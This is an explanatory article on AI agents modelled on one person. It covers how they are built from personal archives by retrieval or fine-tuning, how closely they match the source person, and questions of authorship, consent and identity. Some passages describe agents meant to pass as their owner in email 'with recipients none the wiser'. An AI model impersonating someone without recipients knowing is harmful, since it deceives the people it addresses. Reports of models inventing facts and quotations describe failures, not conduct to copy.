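# AI agents modelled on one person: how they are built, how well they match, and who is author, who must consent and who they are

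## What a model agent is

A model agent is an AI agent that represents one particular person and produces work, or acts, in that person's place. It is built from a personal record made up of the person's writing, messages, notes, images, interviews or activity logs. The person it is modelled on, called the source person, may have built it or may know nothing about it. The American artist Kevin Esherick, for example, has left a model trained on his own works to make art for a year without him, as Assis reports in *The Artist Who Is Making Himself Superfluous*. "Model agent" is not an established term, and most writers on such systems use other words for them. "Model" is used here as in "a model of a ship" and does not refer to the language model, the program on which the agent runs.

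*Sorry, I'm not available. Talk to my AI double* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes an AI agent modelled on Jeremy Allaire, chief executive of Circle, which issues a digital currency. Allaire gave the agent his podcast interviews, his public writing and a body of internal communications so that it would think and write like him. At first it helped him with drafts. He liked the results enough to let it stand in for him in conversations with his more than 1,000 employees, most of whom he has no time to meet.

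### Language models, prompts and agents

A language model is a computer program that continues text. It takes some text, computes a probability for every token that could come next (a token is a short word or a piece of a longer one), picks a likely one, adds it to the text and starts again. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers it calculates with. Training sets the weights. A program runs the model over an enormous body of text, compares its predictions with the tokens that actually followed, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Developers then train the model further, with examples and ratings from people, until it behaves like a polite assistant.

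In *Sense of sentience*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2025) explained chatbots to a correspondent whom she thought too dependent on one. She wrote that a company trains the model to predict the average thing to say next in a context, then adjusts the predictions a little with data about each user. The average continuation of a business letter differs from that of a love letter, and the likely continuation of ten years of one woman's letters may come fairly close to what she would write next. A model agent depends on this effect. *TwinVoice* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a test of how well language models simulate individuals, defines the aim as finding the response that the person would most probably give. Formally, this is the response r for which P(r | H, s, θ) is greatest, where H is the person's history, s is the message or situation that calls for a response, and θ stands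 for the traits that the history reveals.

Apart from what a model learned about a famous person in its original training, the source person's history can reach it in two ways. The first is through the prompt, which is the text that the model receives for one request, including the instructions, any documents and the conversation so far. An agent built this way is context-fed, meaning that the underlying model stays the same and the personal record is sent again as text with every request. The context window, the largest amount of text that the model can take in at once, limits the length of the prompt. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that chats as the paper's lead author. Its prompts were each about 31,000 tokens long, including some 25,000 tokens of old messages, while its model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, could accept up to a million. The second way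 is fine-tuning, which continues the training on one person's work and so changes the model's weights.

An agent is a language model inside a loop of ordinary software. The model writes a request to use a tool, such as one that searches a mailbox or opens a file. The software carries out the request and adds the result to the prompt, and the model writes its next request, until the task is done. What matters most for the user is that an agent, once she authorizes it, can work inside her private accounts, whereas a search engine stays outside them and returns links. *Delegation Rights* (2026) aptly calls such agents "account-level proxies". They read information, fill in forms, draft messages and coordinate tasks with several steps from the user's own account. For the platform, the agent becomes a channel through which the user exercises her rights.

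### Personal agents and personalized agents

Many companies now sell agents that know something about their users, but most of these are not model agents. Wellyanto and colleagues distinguish the two kinds, writing that "personalized agents are tools customized for you; personal agents replicate you". By replication they mean reproducing the person's voice, reasoning and identity in conversation. Their examples of possible personal agents include a virtual chief of staff that answers email as its owner would, "with recipients none the wiser", and a chat program from which grandchildren could seek advice after a grandparent's death. They tested their own agent in the Personal Imitation Game, a variant of the Turing test in which friends of the source person try to tell the agent from him.

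Personalized agents have their own large research literature. The survey *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) includes a category of "delegation assistants", which act for users by learning their preferences and adapting over long periods. One plans trips around the traveller's requirements but isn't judged on whether it sounds like the traveller. Another models the habits of a smartphone's owner.

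The two kinds still overlap. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Avatar Intelligence*, want agents that decide as the user would, not just answer in a style the user likes. In one of their scenarios, a work trip conflicts with a parent–teacher meeting that the user promised weeks ago to attend. The agent looks for a later flight before trying to move the meeting, and if neither can be moved, it asks the user to decide. Such an agent copies the user's judgment about priorities but not their phrasing. Gwern (2025), in *Guardian Angels*, goes further towards replication but still intends the agent to be a tool. He proposes language models that imitate what their user cares about and would choose, and he wants them to "amplify the principal", the person for whom an agent acts, without replacing that person.

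The two kinds perhaps differ most clearly in what counts as a mistake. Suppose someone usually answers difficult letters three weeks late and then apologizes too much. A personalized agent does its job well if it replies promptly and without fuss, but a personal agent that does this has failed, at least as a copy, because its source person would have replied late and apologized. A model agent has to meet the personal agent's standard, and since it also does work for somebody, its owner will often want it to meet the other standard too. When the two conflict, the builder has to choose between an accurate copy and an improved one.

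### Three questions that set it apart

Three things distinguish a model agent from the systems people most easily confuse it with: whose record goes into it, what it does, and in whose name it acts.

| System | Whose record | What it does | In whose name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant with memory | Notes on the user's earlier chats | Answers and drafts on request | Its own, or its maker's |
| Face or voice deepfake | Recordings of the target | Shows or speaks words that somebody else chose | The target's, often without permission |
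| Personalized agent | The user's preferences, calendar and accounts | Carries out tasks | Its own, on the user's authority |
| Model agent | The source person's writing, messages and notes | Answers, writes or acts as that person would | The source person's |

A record of one person does not always distinguish a model agent from an assistant with memory. Bryson tells her correspondent that "your" AI is a small interface onto a model that millions of other people share, with very little data specific to any one user. That fairly describes an assistant with memory, but also a context-fed model agent, which runs on the same shared weights. The difference is that an assistant uses the personal text to address the user, while a model agent uses it to speak as the user. An assistant can become a model agent without any change in its machinery, if its user asks it to answer their mail and sign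 with their name.

Deepfakes differ from model agents on the second question. A deepfake reproduces how a person looks or sounds and needs no information about what that person believes, because its maker supplies the script, whereas a model agent produces the script itself. The two can be combined, and Tech Policy Press' *Deepfakes and Beyond* discusses such combinations of text, audio and video, which typically run on a language model and draw on one person's messages, writings and recordings.

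People who work on the same sort of system disagree on the third question. In *From Role to Person*, Andersson and Elmqvist (2026) propose "twin agents" that give a worker's colleagues access to that worker's knowledge and way of reasoning while the worker is away. They hold that a twin agent should never impersonate the person or commit actions on the person's behalf. By contrast, an email agent whose recipients are supposed to notice nothing is meant to pass for the person. The definition used here covers both kinds of agent, since one that openly says what its source person would probably think is already doing some of that person's work.

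### The names in use

In engineering, "digital twin" originally meant a virtual model of a machine or process that is kept up to date with incoming data. Coll, Lauer-Schmaltz and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the "Digital Me"*, trace the idea to Michael Grieves, who introduced it in 2003, and credit NASA with the name. A human digital twin models a person in the same way. Data flow from the person to the twin, and predictions or advice flow back. To make such a twin conversational, Coll and colleagues give OpenAI's GPT-4o chat logs, vital signs and activity data from wearable devices so that it can talk on the person's behalf. Du and colleagues use "digital twin" more loosely, for any virtual replica of a specific individual, including one built from a fixed history of posts or chats.

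*Cognitive Digital Twins* (Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower and more careful term, "cognitive digital twin". Such a twin represents one particular person rather than an average, usually changes as the person changes, concerns mental life (beliefs, preferences, judgment and communication style), and has practical consequences. The paper gives two invented examples. In the first, a clinic simulates a patient called Diego to see how he might respond to various treatments before it tries one on him, and Diego never interacts with the system himself. In the second, a designer called Maya buys a product that learns from her emails, meeting transcripts and past decisions, then drafts her replies and attends her less important meetings. Only Maya's twin is a model agent, because it does work in her place. Diego's has the same kind of content, but other people use it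 to help them make decisions about him.

Philosophers and ethicists tend to say "digital duplicate". *Ethics of 'digital duplicates' or AI simulations of real people* (Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to AI models that emulate real individuals, living, recently dead or historical. Journalists write about "clones" and "doubles". The usual legal term is "digital replica", but most of the laws that use it cover only a voice or a visual image, so they leave out an agent that copies only how somebody writes and decides.

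### From archives to agents

The idea of a personal archive came long before model agents. In 1945 the American engineer Vannevar Bush imagined the Memex, a machine for storing all of a person's books, records and letters and consulting them quickly. In *MyLifeBits*, Gemmell, Bell and colleagues at Microsoft set out to build it as a store for all of a person's digital media. Gordon Bell was his own test subject. According to Microsoft (2009), he scanned his papers and wore an automatic camera and a strap that recorded his biometrics, and by about 2001 he had hundreds of thousands of files. His colleague Jim Gemmell called the collection a "big mess" that Bell "couldn't do much with". Finding things in the archive was harder than storing them, and nobody expected it to write anything. Gemmell, Bell and Lueder (2006), in a second *MyLifeBits* article, presumed that a single terabyte disk would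 hold what a moderately active professional accumulates in a lifetime.

Programs that talk as one person had started on a small scale by then. Computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University had already made one that answered viewers' questions as Einstein. *Digital immortality* (Humphries, 2018) described a more ambitious plan by Hossein Rahnama, who was building an avatar of a financial company's chief executive from the man's personal data and correspondence. After the executive's death, a successor considering a takeover bid could ask the avatar about it in a chat window. Language models made such programs much easier to build. Coll and colleagues mention an influencer with over 1.8 million followers who in 2023 trained a GPT-based model on 2,000 hours of her content and charged fans by the minute to talk to it. People have also turned to such programs in private grief, and *His Girlfriend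 Died. Eight Years Later, An AI Version Of Her Replied* (Simon-Lawrence, 2026) describes one bereaved man who did. All of these programs respond only when someone asks them a question.

The agents of 2025 and 2026 also act. Wu and colleagues list four: Grok Bot, Meta's Muse, Cue, and OpenAI's dots. These agents continue work between conversations, use the owner's applications and ask for approval when something important is at stake. Muse, for example, asks before it sends a message or buys anything. Wu and colleagues see them as a shift from a "human in the loop", who steers the main decisions, to a "human on the loop", who steps in at a few checkpoints. Most of these products are personalized agents in the sense given above. Cue's makers even envision agents with their own email address, phone and wallet, which is nearly the opposite of acting under the owner's name. Personalized agents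 are now close to model agents, however. Wellyanto and colleagues report that in August 2026 OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT read, search and send a user's Apple Messages. The same program can then draw on a long personal record and reply from the owner's account.

Using a model agent raises questions of fidelity, authorship, consent and identity. It is unclear what even counts as an error of fidelity. As Andersson and Elmqvist point out, a colleague who doubts a twin agent's answer cannot tell whether the agent has the person wrong, whether the colleague does, or whether the language model has made something up. Allaire's agent may draft a memo that he corrects and signs, or it may tell an employee something that he has never read, and it is not obvious that he is the author in both cases. Consent concerns more people than the source person. In the archive used for Wellyanto and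 colleagues' agent, other people had written about six in ten messages. On identity, Bonagiri and colleagues say as part of their definition that a cognitive digital twin is "a representation of a person, not the person". Philosophers who think of a person as a pattern of memories and dispositions may want an argument for that.

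## Building the agent from a personal record

The builder of a context-fed agent has to obtain a personal record and choose which small part of it to send to the language model with each request. The system Wellyanto and colleagues built for their lead author is a good example to follow from start to finish, because they give the size of nearly every part and print the full prompt template. They worked from his private messages, a personality test, a profile of his writing style and an autobiography. Other builders have started from interviews, published work or a log of somebody's computer activity.

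### Collecting and cleaning the messages

The lead author had messages from 2013 to 2024 on six platforms. He used an open-source program to copy his iMessages from the database on his Mac, and he exported his WhatsApp chats from the app. He had to request the rest from the companies, which must hand over a user's data under privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. In total, he collected 434,085 messages in 4,637 conversations with 2,949 people.

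The messages are spread very unevenly across platforms and conversations. Facebook Messenger supplied 65% of the messages. Tinder supplied over a quarter of the conversations but only 1.2% of the messages, and because the dating platforms export only the user's own messages, the archive lacks the other side of those conversations. Half of all the conversations contain five messages or fewer, while the longest has 10,004. The paper's figures imply that the longest quarter of the conversations holds more than four fifths of the messages, so the archive mostly shows how he writes to a limited circle of people.

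Wellyanto and colleagues then put every message into one format and removed links, pictures and automatic notifications. The lead author reviewed the conversations by hand and removed the sensitive ones. The team also replaced each correspondent's name with a code and deleted the key, to protect people who had never agreed to be in the archive. But an agent that cannot connect a friend's name with that friend's old messages will miss things the real person would remember.

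In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prepared a second archive, containing 72,652 messages from a volunteer over about ten years. They merged messages that one person sent within two minutes and used a five-minute window to pair a message with its reply. They also pruned repetitive replies that carry little information, such as acknowledgments. The cleaned data are easier to use, but they probably make the volunteer look more talkative than in life, because the pruning removes many replies like "ok".

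### Finding the right pieces

The lead author's archive was too long to fit in a prompt to his model. If his messages averaged 16 tokens each, as those in Guo and colleagues' archive do, the archive would come to nearly seven million tokens, about seven times the limit of Gemini 1.5 Pro. Retrieval avoids this problem by sending the model only the passages that seem relevant to the conversation.

The software first cuts the archive into pieces, in this case of 500 tokens, or some thirty messages. An embedding model, which is a smaller neural network than the language model, then turns each piece into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers or more. Its developers have trained it to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings, so "my flight got cancelled" should land near "stuck at the airport again" although the two share no words. Indexing the archive in this way took about four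 hours. After that, whenever a message arrives, the embedding model turns the query into a vector as well. In this system the query is the whole conversation so far. The software then looks for the stored pieces whose vectors lie closest to it, and the usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| |p|)

Here q is the vector of the query and p the vector of a stored piece. The dot product q · p multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results (q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + qₙpₙ). The length |q| is the square root of q₁² + q₂² + … + qₙ², and |p| is calculated the same way. Dividing by the lengths makes the result depend only on the angle between the vectors, so it is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. With vectors of just two numbers, a query of (1, 2) scores 1 against (2, 4), 0.8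 against (2, 1) and 0 against (−2, 1), so the software would retrieve (2, 4) first.

Wellyanto and colleagues took the 50 closest pieces every time, which added about a second to each reply. By the estimate above, those 50 pieces are less than half a percent of the archive. The team chose both numbers, 500 and 50, without trying others. Guo and colleagues took at most five passages, each with a cosine of at least 0.35 to the query, and used a second threshold of 0.92 to remove near-duplicates.

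The system can be very simple. In *Building the Tesseract*, on CUNY Commons, the artist and teacher Ryan Seslow describes his own version, in which his laptop compares a query with all of about 1,100 documents and returns an answer immediately.

### Assembling the prompt and generating a reply

The software next puts the retrieved pieces together with everything else the language model needs. The lead author's agent had to chat with his friends about an invented emergency, such as a runaway train, and its prompt had these parts:

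| Part of the prompt | Tokens (approx.) | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 1,500 | How to imitate, and what to avoid |
| State of the game | 130 | Topic, time left, chat so far |
| Personality scores | 400 | Test results put into words |
| Style profile | 600 | Habits of vocabulary, grammar and spelling |
| Autobiography | 3,300 | Facts, history, values |
| Old messages | 25,000 | The 50 retrieved pieces |

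The instructions tell the model that it is not a helpful assistant. They forbid bullet points, repeated messages and any biographical fact not in the autobiography or the old messages. Only the game state and the retrieved pieces change between requests.

The smaller parts make up for what the messages lack. Core facts about a person rarely appear in chats, presumably because friends already know them. The 2,400-word autobiography, which took the lead author an hour to write, supplied them. The style profile corrected details that the model misread. For example, the lead author writes "ok2", which is Indonesian slang, and the model treated it as a typo until the profile included it. The personality scores seemed the least useful part and mainly offset the model's default politeness. These are the builders' impressions, since they never tested the agent with one part removed.

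Generating a reply took about 11 seconds and cost 3.9 cents. The software then displayed the text at 40 words a minute so it looked typed. Nobody can run this agent again, because Google has retired Gemini 1.5 Pro and the team destroyed the messages and the index when the study ended.

### Interviews and trait scores

A shorter record makes retrieval unnecessary. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI program interview 1,052 American adults by voice for about two hours each. The program followed an existing sociological script, which covers the person's life story and views on matters such as policing, and made up its own follow-up questions. The transcripts average 6,491 words, short enough to fit whole in the prompt. In the latest version of the study, the language model Claude Opus 5.5 receives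 the transcript with an instruction to imitate the interviewee. *InterviewSim* (2026) uses interviews that are already public, so it needs no new interviews but works only for people who have been interviewed at length.

An interview conveys a person's opinions better than their style. In Scientific American's *I Gave My Personality to an AI Agent. Here's What Happened Next*, a journalist meets the agent built from his own two-hour interview and first notices that it does not speak like him. Michael Bernstein, one of Park's co-authors, told him that two hours are nowhere near enough to capture a person but do seem enough "to gather a sense of your attitudes".

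Trait scores compress a person much further. The lead author of the message-based agent took a test of 120 multiple-choice questions, which measures five broad traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), each divided into six narrower facets. Each facet gets a score from 4 to 20, which a fixed scheme turns into words. For cheerfulness, a score of 4 becomes "gloomy", 5 to 8 "a bit gloomy", 9 to 12 "neither gloomy nor cheerful", 13 to 15 "a bit cheerful" and 16 to 20 "cheerful". The scheme is lopsided, because a score four points above the middle score of 12 becomes "cheerful" but one four points below it becomes only "a bit gloomy".

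*YeasierAgent* (He, 2026) turns traits into behaviour more directly. The extraversion score sets how talkative the agent is, and the conscientiousness score limits how much it may do on its own. The designer sets these rules, and two people with the same score get the same behaviour from their agents, however differently they show the trait themselves.

Lin, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *AI YOU Town*, do without a questionnaire. A language model reads the user's conversations and estimates a profile of 22 dimensions, among them loneliness and attachment style, and leaves a dimension blank if it finds too little evidence. They update the profile as the conversation goes on, because a model that gets a description of a character only once tends to drift away from it, contradicting itself and losing the tone. Each new estimate x of a numerical trait comes with a confidence c between 0 and 1.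 The system turns the confidence into a variance, v = max(0.001, 1 − c), so that a confident estimate has a small variance. It then combines x with the current mean μ and its variance σ²:

1/σ²(new) = 1/σ² + 1/v

μ(new) = σ²(new) × (μ/σ² + x/v)

Suppose the current estimate of someone's extraversion is 0.5 with a variance of 0.25, and a new conversation suggests 0.8 with a confidence of 0.75, which corresponds to a variance of 0.25. Because the variances are equal, the new mean is halfway between the two estimates, at 0.65, and the variance falls to 0.125.

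### Memory files and screen capture

The lead author's archive stopped in 2024, and his agent never added to it. An agent that works for someone over months has to store new events, usually by reusing its retrieval system. After a conversation, a language model writes a short note of what seems worth keeping, and the software saves it so that a later search can find it. Lin and colleagues divide this store into working memory for the current exchange, episodic memory for past events and semantic memory for general knowledge about the person.

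Commercial assistants already use personal records. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, standing instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail among the sources ChatGPT can draw on. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, keeps memory files about the user's preferences and recurring tasks, but OpenAI's *Memories* advises people not to rely on these files for rules that must always apply. The same advice suits agents modelled on one person. If that person never discusses salaries in writing, for example, the rule belongs in the fixed part of the prompt, because a search might not retrieve a note about it.

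Notes are shorter than the originals but lose detail. *CloneMem* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used language models to invent ten people and write one to three years of diaries, posts, messages and emails for each, in most cases over 500,000 tokens. It then tested systems on questions that a close friend might ask. With 20 passages per question and GPT-4o-mini as the language model, a plain similarity search found 40% of the relevant entries. Two systems that condense and reorganize the record, A-Mem and Mem0, found 39% and 25%. In another comparison, a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, chose the right multiple-choice answer 86% of the time when it searched only original entries and 70% when it searched only extracted notes. With ten passages the gap was only about four points, so the size of the loss is uncertain. Even so, anyone building an agent from a personal record should at least keep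 the originals.

Recording what a person does on a computer captures things that never get into their messages, such as the order in which they carry out a task. In August 2026 OpenAI released Computer History for Macs. *OpenAI's new ChatGPT feature logs your keystrokes* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it logs clicks, keystrokes, shortcuts and switches between apps. It periodically turns these events into text summaries and memory files (IT Brief Australia). A user could then do a job once and ask for it as a "skill", a reusable automation, though MacStories has yet to see how well that works. An earlier version took screenshots and, according to OpenAI's *Chronicle*, used the text that software extracted from them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wants to go further, and said in August that a ChatGPT that continuously monitors screen, meetings and calls could appear within six months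 (IANS, *Next‑gen ChatGPT to constantly watch users' screens, meetings for context-sensitive assistance*, 2026).

Research systems collect similar material. The agent in *Deep Personalization* (2026) receives screenshots from before and after each action, broader summaries of earlier activity, and a note of whether the user accepted or dismissed its last few suggestions. *cotomi Act* (2026) uses a language model to turn a log of a worker's browsing into task lists, wiki pages and timelines. These tools assist the user and do not stand in for them, but what they collect could serve as the record for an agent modelled on that person.

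Computer History deletes the raw events after 48 hours and keeps the summaries, so the machine then has nothing left with which to correct a wrong summary. *Activity Frames* (2026) describes a better design, in which every memory links to the raw rows it came from. The format also separates what the software measured from what a model inferred, so that an invented label cannot be mistaken for a fact.

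### Gaps in the record

Seslow found that a record can look complete when it isn't. Years earlier he had exported his website into yearly files for training a model on his work. When he opened them in 2026, almost every entry read "No content available", because the script had saved image file names but none of his writing. His file of captions for animated images had 1,593 rows, all of them error messages. A model fine-tuned on the website files would have reproduced little but the placeholder. He went back to the live site and collected 1,160 posts and pages, about 357,000 words from 2008 to 2026.

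A platform's tools can also give a misleading picture. Seslow had made 168 pieces on an online art market, but its tools cleanly returned only the 16 still for sale. An agent built from that list would have portrayed him as an artist who had sold little of his work. He recovered 158 complete entries from the public blockchain where the market records its works.

When the record has no answer, the language model supplies a likely one. The journalist's agent correctly answered that his family had dogs when he was growing up. He had told the interviewer only that his sister and parents have dogs now, and that his childhood in Colorado was full of camping trips. When asked for an embarrassing moment, the same agent made up a story about him falling onto a table of snacks while dancing at a college party. The model produced both answers in the same way, and a stranger could not tell which one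 was true.

Hu and colleagues found a subtler version of this. Their fictional people sometimes searched for jobs at length without deciding anything, and the models interpreted this as a commitment to leave. When someone changed their mind for inner reasons, the models gave a more familiar explanation instead, such as a moment of insight brought on by a child. Hu and colleagues want memory systems to record "no decision yet" as a separate state, and models to say when the record doesn't contain the answer. Wellyanto and colleagues instructed their agent to show this kind of restraint, and they saw few invented facts in the logs. But they also told it not to repeat messages, and it still repeated itself.

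Seslow has a small language model on his laptop that answers questions from his posts and cites them, but it sometimes invents a quotation and attributes it to him. The version on his public website therefore only searches his writing and links to it.

Invented details become a more serious problem once an agent saves its own conversations. Lin and colleagues treat the twin's simulated interactions as new evidence about the user and feed them back into the profile. If the party story were saved this way, a later search could return it as a memory.

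### The wrong passage

Cosine similarity finds passages on the same subject, which may not be the passages that show how the person would respond. When the lead author's agent talked with a friend about a stranded elephant, the best guide to its tone was probably the way he had joked or argued with that friend before. But the query was mostly about the elephant, and the search had no separate way to match the relationship. Early prototypes showed how much the relationship matters. One that drew only on his family's WhatsApp messages was polite and reserved, while one that retrieved only from Tinder was aggressively flirty. The final system pooled all six platforms, and its builders think future systems should take account of who the agent is talking to.

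Retrieval can also fail by returning a phrase without its context. One friend noticed that the agent wrote "let's gooooo", which the real man tends to save for the end of a chat, far too early. Splitting conversations into pieces may be part of the cause, because a piece may not show whether the conversation was beginning or ending.

Retrieving more passages does not always help. In Hu and colleagues' tests, retrieving 20 passages instead of five lowered the small model's score on multiple-choice questions from 79% to 69%, apparently because the extra passages added too much irrelevant material. GPT-4o-mini stayed at about 87%. Both models are weak by the standards of late 2026, and a stronger one should handle a long, noisy prompt better. But Hu and colleagues warn that their synthetic diaries may be less messy than a real person's files.

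### Flattering and outdated records

Three of the four inputs to the lead author's agent were his own descriptions of himself: his answers to a personality test, an assessment of his style and an autobiography. If he thinks he is more patient than he is, the agent will be too patient. Park and colleagues asked their participants for a short paragraph about themselves, and agents given these paragraphs predicted survey answers no better than agents given only demographic facts such as age and education. The paragraphs may have contained too little information, so this result need not mean that participants flattered themselves.

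A record of a person's behaviour can be used to check their self-description. Seslow let an AI session examine his folders and timestamps rather than what he calls "the story I tell about myself". The files showed that he kept starting and abandoning the same project, and that he had three times begun an AI trained on his own work, each time under a different name. An agent built from his statements about his art would have left this out, though he might prefer that.

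Records also go out of date. Guo and colleagues gave their agent the latest year of the volunteer's messages, then the latest two, and so on up to ten. The replies came to resemble the volunteer's real ones more closely until about eight years, after which the scores levelled off and slipped a little. This suggests that very old messages can make the match slightly worse. Eight years is not a general rule, though, because the scores measure overlap in wording for one person, on a system that combined memory with fine-tuning.

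A profile that keeps updating can also go stale. In Lin and colleagues' formula, each observation shrinks the variance and nothing increases it, so later observations move the mean less. If every estimate has the same confidence as in the example above, the hundredth conversation moves the mean by only about 1% of the difference between it and the new estimate. If someone became much more outgoing after changing jobs, they would have to talk to the system for a very long time before their agent reflected the change.

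Wellyanto and colleagues call the gradual divergence between a person and their agent "identity drift" and suggest detecting it with their game. A product could occasionally show a friend a message and ask whether the person or the agent wrote it. If the friend could tell, the software would load newer messages.

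## Training a model on one person's work

Fine-tuning moves a language model's weights towards one person's way of writing, so that afterwards even a short prompt can bring it out.

### Training pairs and the loss

The training program needs pairs of inputs and the outputs the person actually produced. Private messages supply these readily, since most replies answer an earlier message. Books are harder to use because nobody wrote down a request for each page. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) bought the complete works of 30 living authors as e-books and cut them into excerpts of 250 to 650 words. OpenAI's GPT-4o then described what happens in each excerpt. Each input combined this description with an instruction to write a passage of the same length in the author's style, and the output was the original excerpt. A model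 trained this way can write a scene the author never wrote, in the author's style, from a description.

During training, the program measures how badly the model predicts each output. For an input x and an output made of the tokens y₁, y₂, …, yₙ, the loss is

L = −[log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

Each P is the probability the model gave to the token the person really wrote next. Suppose someone ends emails with "cheers", but the model expects "best" and gives "cheers" a probability of only 0.02. That token adds −log 0.02, or 3.9, to the loss. If training raises the probability to 0.5, the token adds only 0.7. As in the original training, the program adjusts the weights slightly to lower the total loss, then goes on to the next pairs. One pass through all the pairs is an epoch. Chakrabarty and colleagues ran three epochs for most authors and one for four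 authors with more text, including Margaret Atwood.

Training adjusts the model to predict the person's words, and the loss has no separate term for their beliefs. If the model learns one of the person's opinions, it does so because that helps it predict the next word.

### Low-rank adaptation

Full fine-tuning changes every weight, so each person needs a complete copy of the model. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights and takes up about 350 gigabytes, so a hundred copies would take up 35 terabytes. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) proposed low-rank adaptation, a much smaller change that most of the personal models described here use in some form.

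A language model keeps most of its weights in matrices, large tables of numbers. Low-rank adaptation freezes each chosen matrix W and trains a correction to it:

W′ = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The builder sets r, the rank, to a low number, and the program trains r × (d + k) values. For example, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds 16,777,216 values. At rank 16, B and A hold 65,536 values each, so the program trains 131,072 values, or 0.8% of the number in the full matrix. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses a rank of 8, which would halve the number of trained values.

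The product BA is as large as W, so the correction can change every weight, but it can't change them all independently. At rank 1, B is a single column and A a single row, so every row of BA is a multiple of A. For example, the column (1, 2) and the row (3, 5) give a matrix with the rows (3, 5) and (6, 10). At rank 16, every row of the correction is a mixture of the same 16 rows. Hu and colleagues guessed that adapting a trained model to a new task takes only a simple change of this kind, and in GPT-3 a rank of one or two could be enough. B starts as all zeros, so the model begins exactly as it was.

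The trained part, the adapter, took up 35 megabytes for GPT-3. A company could therefore keep one large model and a small file for each customer, and switch between customers by subtracting one adapter's changes to the model's weights and adding another's.

The restriction also seems to help when the record is small. Guo and colleagues had about 1.16 million tokens of their volunteer's messages and a model with 7 billion weights, or about 6,000 weights per token. Training all the weights made the model substantially worse, and they used a rank-4 adapter instead. An earlier project, *AI-native Memory* (2024), concluded from its first experiments that an adapter on a model of that size is enough to capture one user's memory.

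### Against trained writers

The best evidence that fine-tuning can reproduce an individual's style comes from a contest Chakrabarty and colleagues held between AI models and 28 writers, nearly all from leading American creative writing programmes. The task was to write up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 admired authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. The writers received 20 excerpts from the author's work, a description of the author's style and a summary of a real passage. They earned $75 for each piece and had no time limit.

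GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same prompt. For the 30 living authors, Chakrabarty and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on the author's complete works, leaving out the passage to be imitated. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared pairs of texts, one by a person and one by a model, without knowing which was which. They chose the better-written text in some trials and the one closer to the author's original in others, making 10,920 judgments in total.

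| Readers and question | Odds ratio, prompted AI | Odds ratio, fine-tuned AI | Chance of choosing fine-tuned AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, style | 0.16 | 8.16 | 74% |
| Trained writers, quality | 0.13 | 1.87 | 58% |
| General readers, style | 1.06 | 16.65 | 80% |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 | 5.42 | 70% |

A ratio above 1 means that readers favoured the machine. The ratios can make the preferences seem stronger than they were. If the machine has a 74% chance of being chosen, its odds are about 2.85 to 1 and the human writer's are 1 to 2.85, and dividing one by the other gives roughly 8. Trained writers' preference for the machine's quality was modest, at 58%. A companion paper, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), reports the same reversal in percentages. The expert judges preferred the human text 82.7% of the time against prompted AI, but preferred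 the AI text 62% of the time after fine-tuning.

Part of the improvement came from fine-tuning away the assistant's writing habits. The AI detector Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted texts and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among the trained writers, clichés explained about 16% of the link between a text seeming machine-made and losing the comparison before fine-tuning, and almost none of it afterward.

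The amount of text mattered little. The fine-tuned models beat the human writers on style for 29 of the 30 authors, although Tony Tulathimutte had published only two books and Haruki Murakami's model learned from 22. Training a model and generating 100,000 words cost between $25 and $276, with a median of $81. The writers in the study would have charged $25,000 for the same length. The model's cost covers only raw text, and someone would still have to guide the model and edit its output into a book.

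The result rests on 30 machine-written excerpts, one from each fine-tuned model, and several features of the design favoured the machines. The team regenerated an excerpt if it copied the original or left out part of the summary, and had GPT-4o correct grammar and inconsistencies. The summary already specified what would happen in the passage, and deciding that is a large part of a writer's work. The human competitors were also imitating someone else. An agent modelled on one person competes with that person, but readers in this study never compared a machine imitation of Rushdie with new writing by Rushdie himself. All the imitated authors were well known, so GPT-4o's original training data probably included their books, or at least a good deal written about them. A model of a private person would rarely have this advantage.

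### Two writers and their own archives

People who try this at home get rougher results. In *To each author, a mimetic AI model*, Jenny Hedley describes training a model she calls JenAI on about 280,000 words of her own writing. She chose Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion weights, because its developers had not trained it on a well-known library of pirated books. She fine-tuned it with low-rank adaptation on a 2021 MacBook with 16 gigabytes of memory, using code that the chatbot Claude helped her write. The model was ready within a day, but its writing was bland and sounded like an encyclopaedia.

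She then changed the training, as Hedley explains in *Generative AI model training*. The first version had learned from passages of at most 1,024 tokens, roughly 750 words, which were too short to show how her ideas develop over several paragraphs. For the second, she used longer passages, made the adapter four times as large and raised the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. This version continued a sentence about a hermit crab in the confessional voice of her diaries, expressing a fear of rejection and abandonment that she recognized and found uncomfortable. It sounded the way she had years ago. Her memoir texts dealt largely with painful periods, and she felt that the model turned her life into a "Sad Girl trope". It also invented quotations and attributed them to real authors.

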